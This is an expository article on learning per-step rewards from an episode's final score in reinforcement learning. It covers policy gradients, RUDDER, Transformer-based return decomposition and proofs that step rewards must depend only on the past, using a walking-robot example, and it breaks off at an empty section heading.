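# Learning step rewards from an episode's final score: Transformer return decomposition, hand-designed reward shaping, and the risks of a learned reward

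## Background: learning from one score per episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the textbook version, the environment returns a reward after every action. In many tasks, nobody can supply a reward for each action, so the agent gets a single score at the end of the attempt. A game of Go, for example, lasts hundreds of moves and ends in one win or loss. Return decomposition methods train a model, often a Transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models), to split the final score into rewards for individual steps, which the agent then learns from.

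### States, actions and returns

The running example is *Walker2D*, a standard Gymnasium test environment that simulates a two-legged robot moving in a vertical plane. At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ and responds with an action aₜ. In Walker2D, the state is 17 numbers for the height of the torso, the angles of the joints and the speeds of all of these, and the action is six torques, one per joint. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, and an episode runs for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, unless the robot falls first. The trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

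The agent chooses actions by a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A neural network with parameters θ computes those probabilities, and learning means changing θ. The policy has to be somewhat random, since an agent that always took the same action in a given state would never find out what the other actions lead to.

The return is the total reward of an episode. In the published version of the task, the robot receives a reward at every step for its forward speed, plus a bonus for staying upright and minus a small penalty for large torques. The running example removes the bonus and the penalty and withholds the speed rewards. Instead, the simulator reports the net distance the robot travelled, R, at the end of the episode. R is the sum of the forward speeds at all the steps multiplied by 0.008, so the total speed reward is unchanged apart from that constant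 factor. The agent loses only the information about how much each step added to or subtracted from the distance.

Many algorithms also multiply a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a bit more than a third of its original value.

### One score as a problem setting

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) formally studied this setting in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. They were motivated by the difficulty of collecting more frequent ratings. A human rater would take too long to score every moment of a self-driving car's behaviour, and users asked for ratings at each stage of an interface may come to dislike it. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) limited the feedback further, to a single label of good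 or bad for the whole trajectory.

In small problems, one score per episode is enough information to learn from. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and the score is a sum of unknown step rewards. Each episode then gives one linear equation, in which the score equals each state-action pair's reward times its number of visits, summed over all pairs, plus noise. Efroni and colleagues estimate the rewards from these equations by least squares. They prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

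In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked how much an agent gains from more frequent scores. They cut each episode of H steps into m equal segments and score each segment. When the score is a sum, the best achievable shortfall, to their surprise, does not depend on m. When the score is a thumbs up or down, more segments help greatly because the bound on the shortfall contains a factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest possible step reward. Doubling the number of segments reduces that factor to its square root. The total reward over a long segment can be so large that the thumbs up or down hardly ever changes and therefore carries little information.

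So a summed score can be enough to learn from if the algorithm models the step rewards behind it. But the robot's 17 continuous readings never repeat exactly, so the algorithm can't rely on counting visits to each state. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) also drop the assumption that the score is a sum of known form in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers usually use policy gradients for problems like these, but basic policy gradients use the score much more crudely.

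### The basic policy gradient

The goal is to raise the agent's expected return, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average of R over the trajectories that the policy produces. A policy gradient method estimates the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest, and moves θ a step in that direction. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course derives this gradient.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of its starting state and, for each step, the policy's probability for the action and the probability of the next state under the environment's physics.

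P(τ) = p(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The expected return is the sum of P(τ)·R(τ) over all trajectories, and only P depends on θ. By the chain rule, ∇P = P·∇log P. Substituting this gives ∇J = E[R(τ)·∇log P(τ)], which is again an average over trajectories, so the agent can estimate it by acting and averaging. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the physics do not involve θ, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. What remains is

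∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Each term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change in θ that would make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The formula adds up these changes and multiplies the sum by the score. The derivation doesn't depend on how R is computed, so the formula works for any score, including a human's overall impression. It also needs no model of the physics.

The drawback is that every action in an episode gets the same credit. If the robot covers six metres, the strong push at step 40 and the stumble at step 400 both get the multiplier 6. OpenAI's sample code copies the episode's return once for each step. The method still works on average because stumbles are more common in short walks than in long ones, and the difference shows over enough episodes.

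Learning from the total alone can take many episodes. Suppose a particular torque at step 400 adds one centimetre to the distance on average, while each of the 1,000 steps contributes independent scatter of about one centimetre. The scatter of the total is then the square root of 1,000, or about 32 centimetres. Detecting the one-centimetre effect in that noise takes on the order of 1,000 episodes, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the episode. If the distance gained at step 400 were known, a few episodes would be enough. Longer episodes also add more random terms to the sum in the formula, which makes the problem worse. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) gives an upper bound on the variance of the estimate that grows with the square of the number of steps. Efroni and colleagues warn that when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the number of episodes needed can grow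 exponentially with their length.

### Reward-to-go, baselines and critics

Most of the standard fixes rely on the fact that, in any state, the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's own choices is zero, because the action probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is. The average is still zero after multiplying ∇log π(a|s) by any quantity that the choice of action cannot affect. Such terms can therefore be added or removed without changing the expected gradient, though they do change the noise in its estimate.

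A reward that arrived before step t is a quantity of this kind, and OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that it drops out of the gradient term for aₜ. The term for each action therefore needs only the reward-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. According to results cited in *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019), the variance of the basic estimator grows polynomially with episode length, while that of the reward-to-go version does not depend on length. The corresponding bound in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) has (1−γ)³ in its denominator, where γ is the discount factor, so it stays finite for endless episodes but grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

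A baseline is a number subtracted from the return before the return is multiplied by the gradient terms. If the robot usually walks five metres, a six-metre episode should count as +1 and a four-metre episode as −1. Without the baseline, they count as +6 and +4, and the update raises the probability of every action in both episodes. The baseline may depend on the state, and the usual choice is the value function V(s), the policy's average return from state s onwards. A second neural network, the critic, learns to predict V(s) by regression on observed returns. An action's advantage is the return it leads to minus the critic's prediction.

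Generalised advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, lets the critic stand in for part of the observed future as well. Its building block is the one-step surprise δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the reward just received plus the change in the critic's forecast. The advantage estimate is

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

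with a second dial, λ, between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the critic's forecasts cancel except for the baseline, and what is left is the actual discounted reward-to-go, noisy but free of the critic's errors. At λ = 0 only the first surprise counts, which cuts the noise and makes the estimate only as good as the critic. Values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best in their locomotion experiments. They also treat γ as a dial of the same sort. A γ below 1 amounts to ignoring effects more than about 1/(1−γ) steps away, which reduces variance and introduces bias if the distant effects were real.

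Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that typically uses these estimates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to take several update steps on each batch of episodes without ruining the policy. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio in the training objective to remove the incentive to push it outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

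These methods all suit frequent rewards, but many stop helping when the only reward arrives at the end. Using reward-to-go changes nothing, because the whole score comes after every action. Discounting does harm because it shrinks the credit that early actions receive. At γ = 0.99, which Liu and colleagues used for tasks of this kind, a reward at step 1,000 is discounted to about 1/23,000 of its value by the time it is credited to the first action.

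A critic that could forecast the final distance would help assign credit, since a forecast that jumped at step 400 would give credit to step 400. But the robot's 17 readings include neither its horizontal position nor the time. From those inputs alone, the critic cannot distinguish a robot that has covered one metre from one that has covered five, so it cannot forecast the total well. If the reward is instead given for speed at every step, the critic has to predict the next stretch of walking from posture and velocity, and the readings are well suited to that. Good step rewards would therefore make the discount and the critic useful again, as well as reducing noise directly.

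### Credit assignment and two remedies

The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to an outcome. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues trace the term to Marvin Minsky in 1961. The problem is difficult because the score arrives after a delay, and because many actions precede the same score, which doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The problem persists in language models, where each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the score may be a single check of the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in this area, notes that common methods such as GRPO, which scores an answer against others to the same prompt, still give every token of an answer the same advantage. Answers to hard competition problems can exceed 30,000 tokens. When a model works as an agent, using tools over many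 turns, the total routinely exceeds 100,000, and one wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of sound actions after it. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes the instability of training on such long tasks to noise in the gradient, the same problem as for the robot.

Two broad methods give the agent a reward at every step. In reward shaping, a designer writes extra rewards by hand, such as one for keeping the torso upright. The best-understood form, potential-based shaping, rewards only changes in a chosen function of the state. In return decomposition, a model learns the step rewards from finished episodes and their scores. Shaping requires the designer to know something about walking, while return decomposition requires data and may produce rewards that are wrong in ways nobody intended.

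When the model is a Transformer, the programmer can choose whether the reward it computes for a step may use information about later steps. A Transformer processes a sequence, here the robot's 1,000 pairs of state and action, through an operation called attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made the core of the design. For each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. It compares the position's query with the key of every position, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. For the robot, this makes a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, in which row 400 holds the weight of each step in the output for step 400. Without restriction, that row covers the whole episode, so the reward for step 400 can depend on a fall at step 900. An attention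 mask prevents this by setting each position's scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The 2017 model uses both versions, with an encoder that reads the full sequence and a decoder in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

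## How a Transformer turns a final score into step rewards

Liu and colleagues train two networks side by side, the agent's policy and a reward model with parameters φ. The reward model takes an episode as input and outputs a step reward, r̂ₜ, for every step. It attends only to the current and earlier steps, so the reward for step 400 can depend only on steps 0 to 400.

### The training loop

One round of training for the walking robot goes like this:

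1. The robot walks a batch of episodes under its current policy, and the simulator reports the distance R of each.
2. The program adds the episodes and their distances to a buffer of stored trajectories.
3. Gradient descent changes φ so that the step rewards within each stored episode come closer to adding up to its distance.
4. PPO updates the policy, using r̂ₜ as the reward for step t.

The next round starts with the new policy and a somewhat better reward model. Gradient descent in the third part reduces the regression loss

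L(φ) = Σ_τ ( Σₜ r̂ₜ − R(τ) )²

where the outer sum runs over the stored trajectories and the inner sum over the steps of each one. This is the least-squares principle of Efroni and colleagues, with a neural network in place of their table of rewards.

The model has only one target, the final score, for its 1,000 outputs. Suppose a walk covers six metres but its predicted rewards add up to 5.2. The derivative of the loss is the same for every step's reward, so this episode alone pushes all 1,000 rewards up equally, including the reward for the stumble. The rewards end up different because one network computes them for all episodes. If stumbles are more common in short walks, training pushes the rewards for stumbles down more often than those for good strides.

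A fit to two very short episodes shows how much the scores determine. In one episode, the agent takes step A and then step B, and the return is 3. In the other it takes A and then C, and the return is 1. An exact fit has to satisfy two equations:

r̂(A) + r̂(B) = 3

r̂(A) + r̂(C) = 1

Subtracting the second from the first gives r̂(B) − r̂(C) = 2. Every exact fit has this difference, which is all the agent needs to choose between B and C after A. But exact fits can give A different rewards. Gradient descent on a table that starts at zero ends with 4/3 for A, 5/3 for B and −1/3 for C, but 0, 3 and 1 fit just as well. A later section covers the harm that non-unique fits can cause.

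### Single steps or whole histories

Liu and colleagues define r̂ on intervals of time steps that the programmer chooses. In the simplest case, every interval is one step, and the reward r̂(sₜ,aₜ) depends only on the current readings and torques. That suits the distance task, since the readings include the robot's speed, but it doesn't suit every score. For example, a judge might ignore the first stumble and deduct a point for each one after that. The readings and torques at the second stumble may be identical to those at the first, in which case r̂(sₜ,aₜ) has to give both stumbles the same reward.

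The other main choice is to give each step t the whole history from step 0 to t. The reward for the second stumble can then depend on the first. Liu and colleagues prefer this choice because it lets the reward use as much information as possible without breaking the condition that keeps the policy gradient valid, as the next section proves. A language model likewise predicts each word from the words before it, and this similarity led them to the Transformer. In their tests, it did better than a plain feed-forward network, which uses only the current step, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the steps one at a time and carries a memory forward.

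### Inside the reward model

For each step, the model joins the robot's 17 readings and six torques into a list of 23 numbers. A feed-forward layer, with the same parameters at every step, converts the list into a vector vₜ. A Transformer encoder then combines the vectors up to step t, and two small layers turn the result into a reward:

hₜ = Transformer(v₀, …, vₜ)

zₜ = sigmoid( w · tanh(W hₜ) )

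r̂ₜ = u · (zₜ hₜ) + b

Training sets the matrix W, the vectors w and u, and the number b. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so zₜ works as a gate, and Liu and colleagues interpret it as the importance of step t. When the gate is close to 0, hₜ has almost no effect and the reward is close to b, whatever happened at that step. The model can therefore give most steps about the same reward and a few steps a different one.

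The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues reads the whole sequence, so the programmer has to add a mask to restrict the model to the past and make the first formula true. The gate adds no information from later steps, because zₜ depends only on hₜ. If the gates were weights that had to add up to 1 over the episode, a fall at step 900 would change the gate at step 400 despite the mask.

Liu and colleagues plotted the attention of a trained model for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The attention rose and fell with the hopping cycle, and both attention and rewards were higher for jumps than for landings. For jumps around step 500, the model attended to steps as far back as a landing at step 130. Liu and colleagues suggest that such plots can identify the steps that matter, but the evidence is weak because almost any function of a hopping robot's readings will rise and fall with the hops.

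### Which episodes the model fits

The fit also depends on which episodes are in the buffer. If the recent walks all cover about five metres, a constant reward of five millimetres per step predicts their lengths almost perfectly but gives the agent no information about its actions. Old episodes add variety, but they may contain behaviour that the current policy no longer produces.

Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of buffer. The online buffer keeps only the most recent episodes. The historical-plus-online buffer adds a separate queue for the highest-scoring episodes, so the model can always compare good walks with current ones. The stratified buffer holds a longer history, and in each round the program draws episodes evenly from five score bands. All three worked reasonably well on Walker2D. The historical-plus-online buffer looked best, and the team used it for their main experiments.

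The fit is never exact, and the residual is R minus the sum of the step rewards. Liu and colleagues use this residual to correct the policy update. The next section derives the correction.

### Rewards as changes in a forecast

An earlier method gets its step rewards from a running forecast of the final score. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained an LSTM to predict the return of the whole episode after every step. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the reward is the change in the prediction:

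r̂ₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

When these differences are summed, every prediction except the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the last remains. If it differs from the true return, RUDDER adds the gap as one extra reward at the end, so that the rewards sum exactly to the true return. Liu and colleagues regard RUDDER as a special case of their own method, with intervals made of consecutive steps.

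In the small example, suppose the agent chooses B and C equally often. The forecast is 2 after A, then rises to 3 after B or falls to 1 after C. The rewards are therefore 2 for A, +1 for B and −1 for C. The difference between B and C is 2, as before. But these rewards also depend on the policy. Once the agent chooses B nine times out of ten, the forecast after A is 2.8, so the reward drops to 0.2 for B and −1.8 for C. The LSTM's forecasts have to be updated as the agent learns.

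Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, two other ways to measure how much each step contributed to a prediction. They preferred differences between predictions because both alternatives use information from later steps to rate an earlier one, which tends to make the rewards noisy. A difference never uses later steps, because the LSTM bases its prediction after step t only on the steps up to t.

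A forecast can still give credit to the wrong step. If the robot's readings did include its horizontal position, the network could predict the distance from the last state alone, and the strides that produced the distance would get no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining away problem, because later states explain away the actions that caused the score. The problem is common because reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the reward. Under that assumption, when the reward comes at the end, the last state must record what every earlier step contributed.

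Their remedy is to give the network the changes between consecutive steps as input. The change in position at step 400 shows how far the robot moved in that step, but not how far it had moved before. To predict the total, the network therefore has to register each contribution when it happens. This reasoning depends on the changes being statistically independent, which can only be roughly true of a walking robot because its strides resemble each other. In their Atari experiments, the input included the current frame as well as the difference between two consecutive frames, so some information about the accumulated score could still get in.

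The LSTM's memory also helps prevent unearned rewards. A feed-forward network predicts the return afresh from each state, and whenever its error changes from one state to the next, the agent receives that change as a reward. An LSTM bases consecutive predictions on nearly the same memory, so its errors are similar from step to step and mostly cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. By default the memory doesn't change, so the reward is zero.

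RUDDER also has its own buffer, which stores episodes whose returns the LSTM predicted badly, and training draws the worst-predicted episodes most often. For a small task, *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses a version of RUDDER with a 16-unit hidden layer in the LSTM and a buffer of 2,048 episodes, and updates the LSTM once every 25 episodes. The loss combines the error of the final prediction with the half-weighted errors of all the earlier ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list very long sequences as a limitation, and for Atari they cut the games into chunks of 500 frames.

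Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, also use differences, but they apply them to part of an episode instead of a forecast of the whole. They cut each episode at a random step c and train a recurrent network so that its values for the two parts add up to the return:

( R̂(first c steps) + R̂(remaining steps) − R )²

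An episode of 1,000 steps can be cut in 999 places, so one score yields many training examples, although they all share the same label. The credit for step t is the change in the value of the first part when step t is added to it. A second network then learns the average of these changes for each state and action. The agent receives that average as its reward, which therefore depends only on the current step.

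### Equal shares of the return

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, showed how far an agent can get without a reward model. They reward a state-action pair with the average return of all the stored trajectories that contain it:

r̂(s,a) = average of R(τ) over the trajectories τ that include (s,a)

They call this uniform credit assignment, because every step of an episode gets the same credit from that episode. Two steps get different rewards only if they occur in different sets of episodes. The program also rescales the returns so that the worst so far is 0 and the best is 1. In the small example, B gets 1, C gets 0, and A, which occurs in both episodes, gets 0.5.

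One test used a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where the only score was the agent's distance from a goal after 150 moves. Across 15,000 episodes, the Transformer learned sensible rewards along the diagonal from the start to the goal. The rewards in the two corners far from this diagonal stayed imprecise, but this did no harm because the agent didn't need to go there.

The robot is never in exactly the same state twice, so there are no repeated visits to average over. Gangwani and colleagues instead give each stored step the rescaled return of its own episode. The strong push and the stumble in a six-metre walk then get the same reward, just as they get the same multiplier in the basic policy gradient. The method still helps because the critic learns from these rewards. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the critic in effect averages over similar moments from many episodes,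 and its estimates are lower for stumbles than for good strides.

The two versions differ in whether a step's reward depends on what happens later in the same episode. On the grid, it does not, because the agent's reward is an average over earlier episodes. For the robot, the reward for step 400 is the return of the same episode, so a fall at step 900 affects it.

### Predicting the return from a random sample of steps

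Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, connected equal shares with the regression loss. They were trying to cut the cost of training. To compare one prediction with one score, the regression loss needs the model's output for all 1,000 steps. Ren and colleagues draw K of the T steps at random, add up their rewards and multiply by T/K to estimate the full sum. The randomized loss is

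L_rand = E[ ( R(τ) − (T/K) · Σ r̂(sₜ,aₜ) )² ]

where the sum covers only the K sampled steps, and the average E is over stored episodes and random draws. Their default is K = 64 for episodes of 1,000 steps. The reward model is a feed-forward network with two layers that takes only the current state and action as input, so its rewards depend on neither the past nor the future.

The sampling also changes which rewards have the lowest loss. The estimated sum is right on average, but it varies with the steps drawn. The expected squared error of a noisy estimate is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Applied to the randomized loss, this rule gives their main theorem:

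L_rand = L + E[ T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K−1)/(T−1)) ]

L is the original regression loss, averaged over episodes, and Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within one episode. The second term penalizes differences between the rewards for different steps.

When K = T, the sample contains every step, so the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as the original. When K = 1, the model has to predict the whole return from a single random step. If all episodes have the same length and the network is flexible enough, the reward that minimizes the loss for each step is the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by T. Apart from scale, these rewards are the equal shares of Gangwani and colleagues. In the small example, A gets 1, B gets 1.5 and C gets 0.5. The episode totals are now 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 1, and the difference between B and C falls from 2 to 1.

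The penalty is considerable even at K = 64. Suppose the distance the robot gains at each step varies within an episode with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The true step rewards predict every total exactly, so their regression loss is zero, but by the theorem their penalty is about 1.5 square metres. A constant reward has no penalty, and its regression loss is the variance of the walking distances. If those distances have a standard deviation of less than about 1.2 metres, the constant reward has a lower combined loss than the true rewards. The model will usually learn step rewards between these two, which vary less than the true ones.

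Ren and colleagues nevertheless argue for the penalty. There are far fewer scores than steps, so many sets of rewards fit the scores, including some that are useless to the agent. The penalty favours the smooth ones. To test this, they estimated the variance term and subtracted it from the loss, which restores the original loss while keeping the sampling that saves computation. The agent did worse without the penalty in most of their tasks. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the Transformer method of Liu and colleagues also performed better with a variance penalty in tasks with several agents.

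### Newer designs with attention

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, dropped the requirement that the step rewards add up to the return. Their method, ARES, needs a fixed set of recorded episodes with their returns, and the recorded agent may have acted at random. A Transformer with one layer and one attention head learns to predict each episode's return at the last step, from the last row of the attention table. After training, ARES runs the model again for each step t, leaving the weight for step t in that row unchanged and setting the others to zero. The output is the reward for step t.

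These outputs need not add up to the return or even come close. Holmes and Chi acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee and that only its results justify it.

The Transformer in ARES has a causal mask, but the rewards it produces can still depend on later steps. The last row of the attention table belongs to the final step, so the mask excludes no steps from it. The query for that row comes from the robot's final state and action, and the row's weights add up to 1 over the whole episode. A fall at step 900 can therefore change the reward for step 400. Later steps have this effect only in the recorded episodes. ARES stores each reward with its state-action pair. During training, ARES looks up the stored pair nearest to the agent's current one, so the agent's reward at step 400 depends on its state and action at that step, not on what happens later.

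Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, deliberately let the reward model use later steps. They study tasks in which each stretch of an episode, called a bag, gets its own score. For example, a self-driving car might get one score for each section of its route. A single score for the whole episode is the special case with one bag.

Their model first runs a Transformer restricted to the past, which produces one vector per step. A second attention layer, this time without a mask, turns the vectors into rewards:

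r̂ₜ = Σ_j softmax( qₜ·kⱼ / √d ) vⱼ

Here j runs over all the steps in the sequence, including those after t. The softmax function produces the attention weights from the query qₜ and the keys kⱼ, which are vectors of length d. Each vⱼ is a single number, so every reward is a weighted average of the same numbers, with different weights for each step.

The loss has two parts. The first is the squared difference between a bag's score and the sum of its step rewards, as in the method of Liu and colleagues. The second is the squared error in predicting the next state from the masked Transformer's output alone. For the walking robot, the second part would add 17 targets per step to the one score per bag, giving the shared layers much more to learn from.

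Tang and colleagues removed the mask because a bag's score need not be a simple sum of independent contributions. For example, a long, risky stride might be worth a lot if the robot keeps its balance and nothing if it falls. They write the reward as r̂(sₜ,aₜ), as though it depended only on the current step, but their formula can give the same stride different rewards in two episodes because of what came later. Training can still use these rewards because the program assigns them to stored steps after the bag has ended.

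*AttnSR* (2026), a method for language-model agents, takes its attention weights from the agent's own network. The weights show which steps the later computation drew on, but not whether those steps helped or hurt. AttnSR gets the sign from the outcome. It subtracts a running average of earlier outcomes from the episode's final reward and multiplies the difference by scaling factors to get a budget, which it divides among the steps before the last one according to their attention. In a better-than-average episode, a mistake that drew a lot of attention therefore gets a large positive reward. The agent also keeps the full final reward, so the budget changes the episode's total reward. Although the attention in AttnSR is causal, every step reward depends on the future because it is calculated from the final outcome.

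## Proofs: why a step reward may depend only on the past

Several of the methods above let later events change the reward for an earlier step, so a fall at step 900 can lower the reward for step 400. Liu and colleagues rule this out because it conflicts with reward-to-go, which credits each action only with the rewards from its own step onwards. If the penalty for the fall is part of the reward for step 400, a later action that caused the fall is not penalized for it.

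### The generalised policy gradient

Write gₜ for ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ). Let R̂ be the sum of an episode's learned step rewards, and Ĵ(θ) the average of R̂ under the policy. Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues gives the gradient of Ĵ. If each reward r̂ₖ depends only on steps 0 to k, and T is the last step, the theorem reads

∇Ĵ = E[ Σₜ Qₜ gₜ ], where Qₜ = r̂ₜ + r̂ₜ₊₁ + … + r̂_T

Qₜ is the reward-to-go. Textbook versions of this result assume a reward depends only on the current state and action, but here it may depend on the whole history.

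The proof starts from the basic policy gradient, which holds for any score, with R̂ in place of R. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of a reward and an action:

∇Ĵ = Σₖ Σₜ E[ r̂ₖ gₜ ]

Now take a pair in which the reward belongs to an earlier step than the action, so k < t. Just before the agent draws aₜ, everything that r̂ₖ depends on has already happened, so r̂ₖ is a known number. Given the history up to that moment, it can move outside the average over actions:

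E[ r̂ₖ gₜ | history ] = r̂ₖ · Σₐ π(a|sₜ) ∇log π(a|sₜ) = r̂ₖ · ∇ Σₐ π(a|sₜ) = r̂ₖ · ∇1 = 0

For continuous actions such as torques, the sum over actions becomes an integral. The average is zero for every possible history, so it is zero overall, and every pair with k < t drops out, leaving only the pairs in the theorem.

*On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) spells out this argument for ordinary rewards because introductory courses often compress it into the word "causality". It also derives the result without dropping any terms. If r̂ₖ depends only on steps 0 to k, its average depends only on the probability of those steps. The gradient of the log of that probability is g₀ + … + gₖ, so r̂ₖ never multiplies the term for a later action. If r̂ₖ also depended on the next five steps, the calculation would need their probabilities too, and r̂ₖ would also multiply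 the terms for those five actions.

The full theorem covers rewards that depend on any set α of time steps. It credits such a reward to every action up to max(α), the last step in the set. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general rule for any network of random choices and costs. The gradient multiplies each choice's term by the sum of all costs the choice can influence. This rule does not depend on which time step a programmer attaches a reward to.

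Liu and colleagues call the required property "forward-looking", which is a confusing name because they define it to mean that the reward does not depend on future states or actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call it causal. They define a reward as causal if the expected reward for a step is the same given the whole episode as given the episode up to that step, so a causal reward may still contain random noise.

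The proof lets a reward depend on slightly more information than either definition does. The reward only has to be fixed before the agent samples its next action, and the next state is known by then. The reward for step 400 could therefore use the robot's speed at the start of step 401.

### A counterexample with two actions

Suppose an episode consists of two actions, a₀ and a₁, each either 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 under the current policy. The return is R = a₁, so a₀ has no effect on it. The policy has one parameter (a logit) for each action, θ₀ and θ₁. The probability that a₁ = 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−θ₁)), and θ₁ is currently 0, so g₁ = a₁ − 1/2. The expected return equals the probability that a₁ = 1, and its derivative with respect to θ₁ is 1/4 at θ₁ = 0. A correct method must therefore give a gradient of 1/4 for θ₁ and 0 for θ₀.

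Consider these step rewards:

r̂₀ = a₁, r̂₁ = 0

These step rewards add up to the return in every episode, so the regression loss is zero. But r̂₀ depends on a₁, which the agent has not yet chosen. The reward-to-go for a₁ is r̂₁, which is always 0, so the gradient for θ₁ is 0 instead of 1/4. The reward-to-go for a₀ is a₁, which is independent of a₀, so the gradient for θ₀ also averages zero. The agent will keep choosing at random no matter how many episodes it trains on.

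A causal split fits the returns just as exactly:

r̂₀ = 1/2, r̂₁ = a₁ − 1/2

The reward-to-go for a₁ is now a₁ − 1/2, so the gradient for θ₁ is E[(a₁ − 1/2)²] = 1/4, which is correct. RUDDER would produce the same rewards with a perfect forecast, because the expected return is 1/2 before the agent chooses a₁ and a₁ afterwards.

Other splits can teach the agent to avoid the action that earns the return. With r̂₀ = 2a₁ and r̂₁ = −a₁, the rewards still add up to R, but the gradient for θ₁ is −1/4. In general, r̂₀ = c·a₁ and r̂₁ = (1 − c)·a₁ give a gradient of (1 − c)/4. The regression loss is zero for every c, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the gradient is right.

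Splitting each episode's return equally among its steps corresponds to c = 1/2, which halves the gradient for θ₁. In an episode of 1,000 steps, reward-to-go with equal shares gives the first action its full gradient and the last action a thousandth of its full gradient.

The full-return estimator, which multiplies every gₜ by the whole sum, stays correct under all of these splits. It multiplies g₁ by r̂₀ + r̂₁ = a₁, and E[a₁(a₁ − 1/2)] = 1/4. But it doesn't depend on how the total is divided among the steps, so the learned split doesn't help the agent.

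Reward-to-go also works again if the program gives each reward at the last step it depends on, which is the role of max(α) in Theorem 1. In the example, the reward r̂₀ = a₁ moves to the second step, the reward-to-go for a₁ becomes a₁, and the gradient is again 1/4. This doesn't help a Transformer without a mask, because all of its step rewards can depend on the final step. They would all move to the end of the episode, and the agent would again receive a single score.

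Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards preserves the optimal policies as long as each episode's total stays the same, even if the new rewards aren't causal. With r̂₀ = a₁ and r̂₁ = 0, a policy that always chooses a₁ = 1 still collects the most reward, but reward-to-go gives the agent no gradient towards that policy.

### Keeping the future out of the reward model

Liu and colleagues assert that the Transformer meets the condition because it builds the vector for each word from the words before it. That is true of the decoders in language models, but one of the two papers they cite for the Transformer's success introduces BERT, a model designed to read in both directions. Their reward model uses an encoder, which needs a mask to meet the condition, and they don't describe one. If their program had no mask, Theorem 1 does not cover their experiments.

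The regression loss can't reveal a missing mask, since the non-causal rewards in the example fit perfectly. A direct test is to change the state and action at step 900 of a stored episode and run the reward model again. If any reward before step 900 changes, the model is using the future. The same test catches leaks outside the attention layers if it includes all the processing after the model. For example, subtracting the episode's mean reward from every step makes each reward depend on the whole episode, as does spreading the residual evenly over the steps to make the rewards add up exactly.

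A method can also use the future to compute credit and then average over it. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) take a finished episode and simulate how it would have ended if the agent had resampled some of its actions. They divide the difference in outcome among the actions by Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint gain. Each action's credit depends on the whole episode, but their theory defines the step reward as the average credit for each state and action, which depends only on the current step. They prove that these rewards preserve the optimal policy, which is a weaker guarantee than a correct gradient, as the two-action example shows.

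### Correcting for the residual

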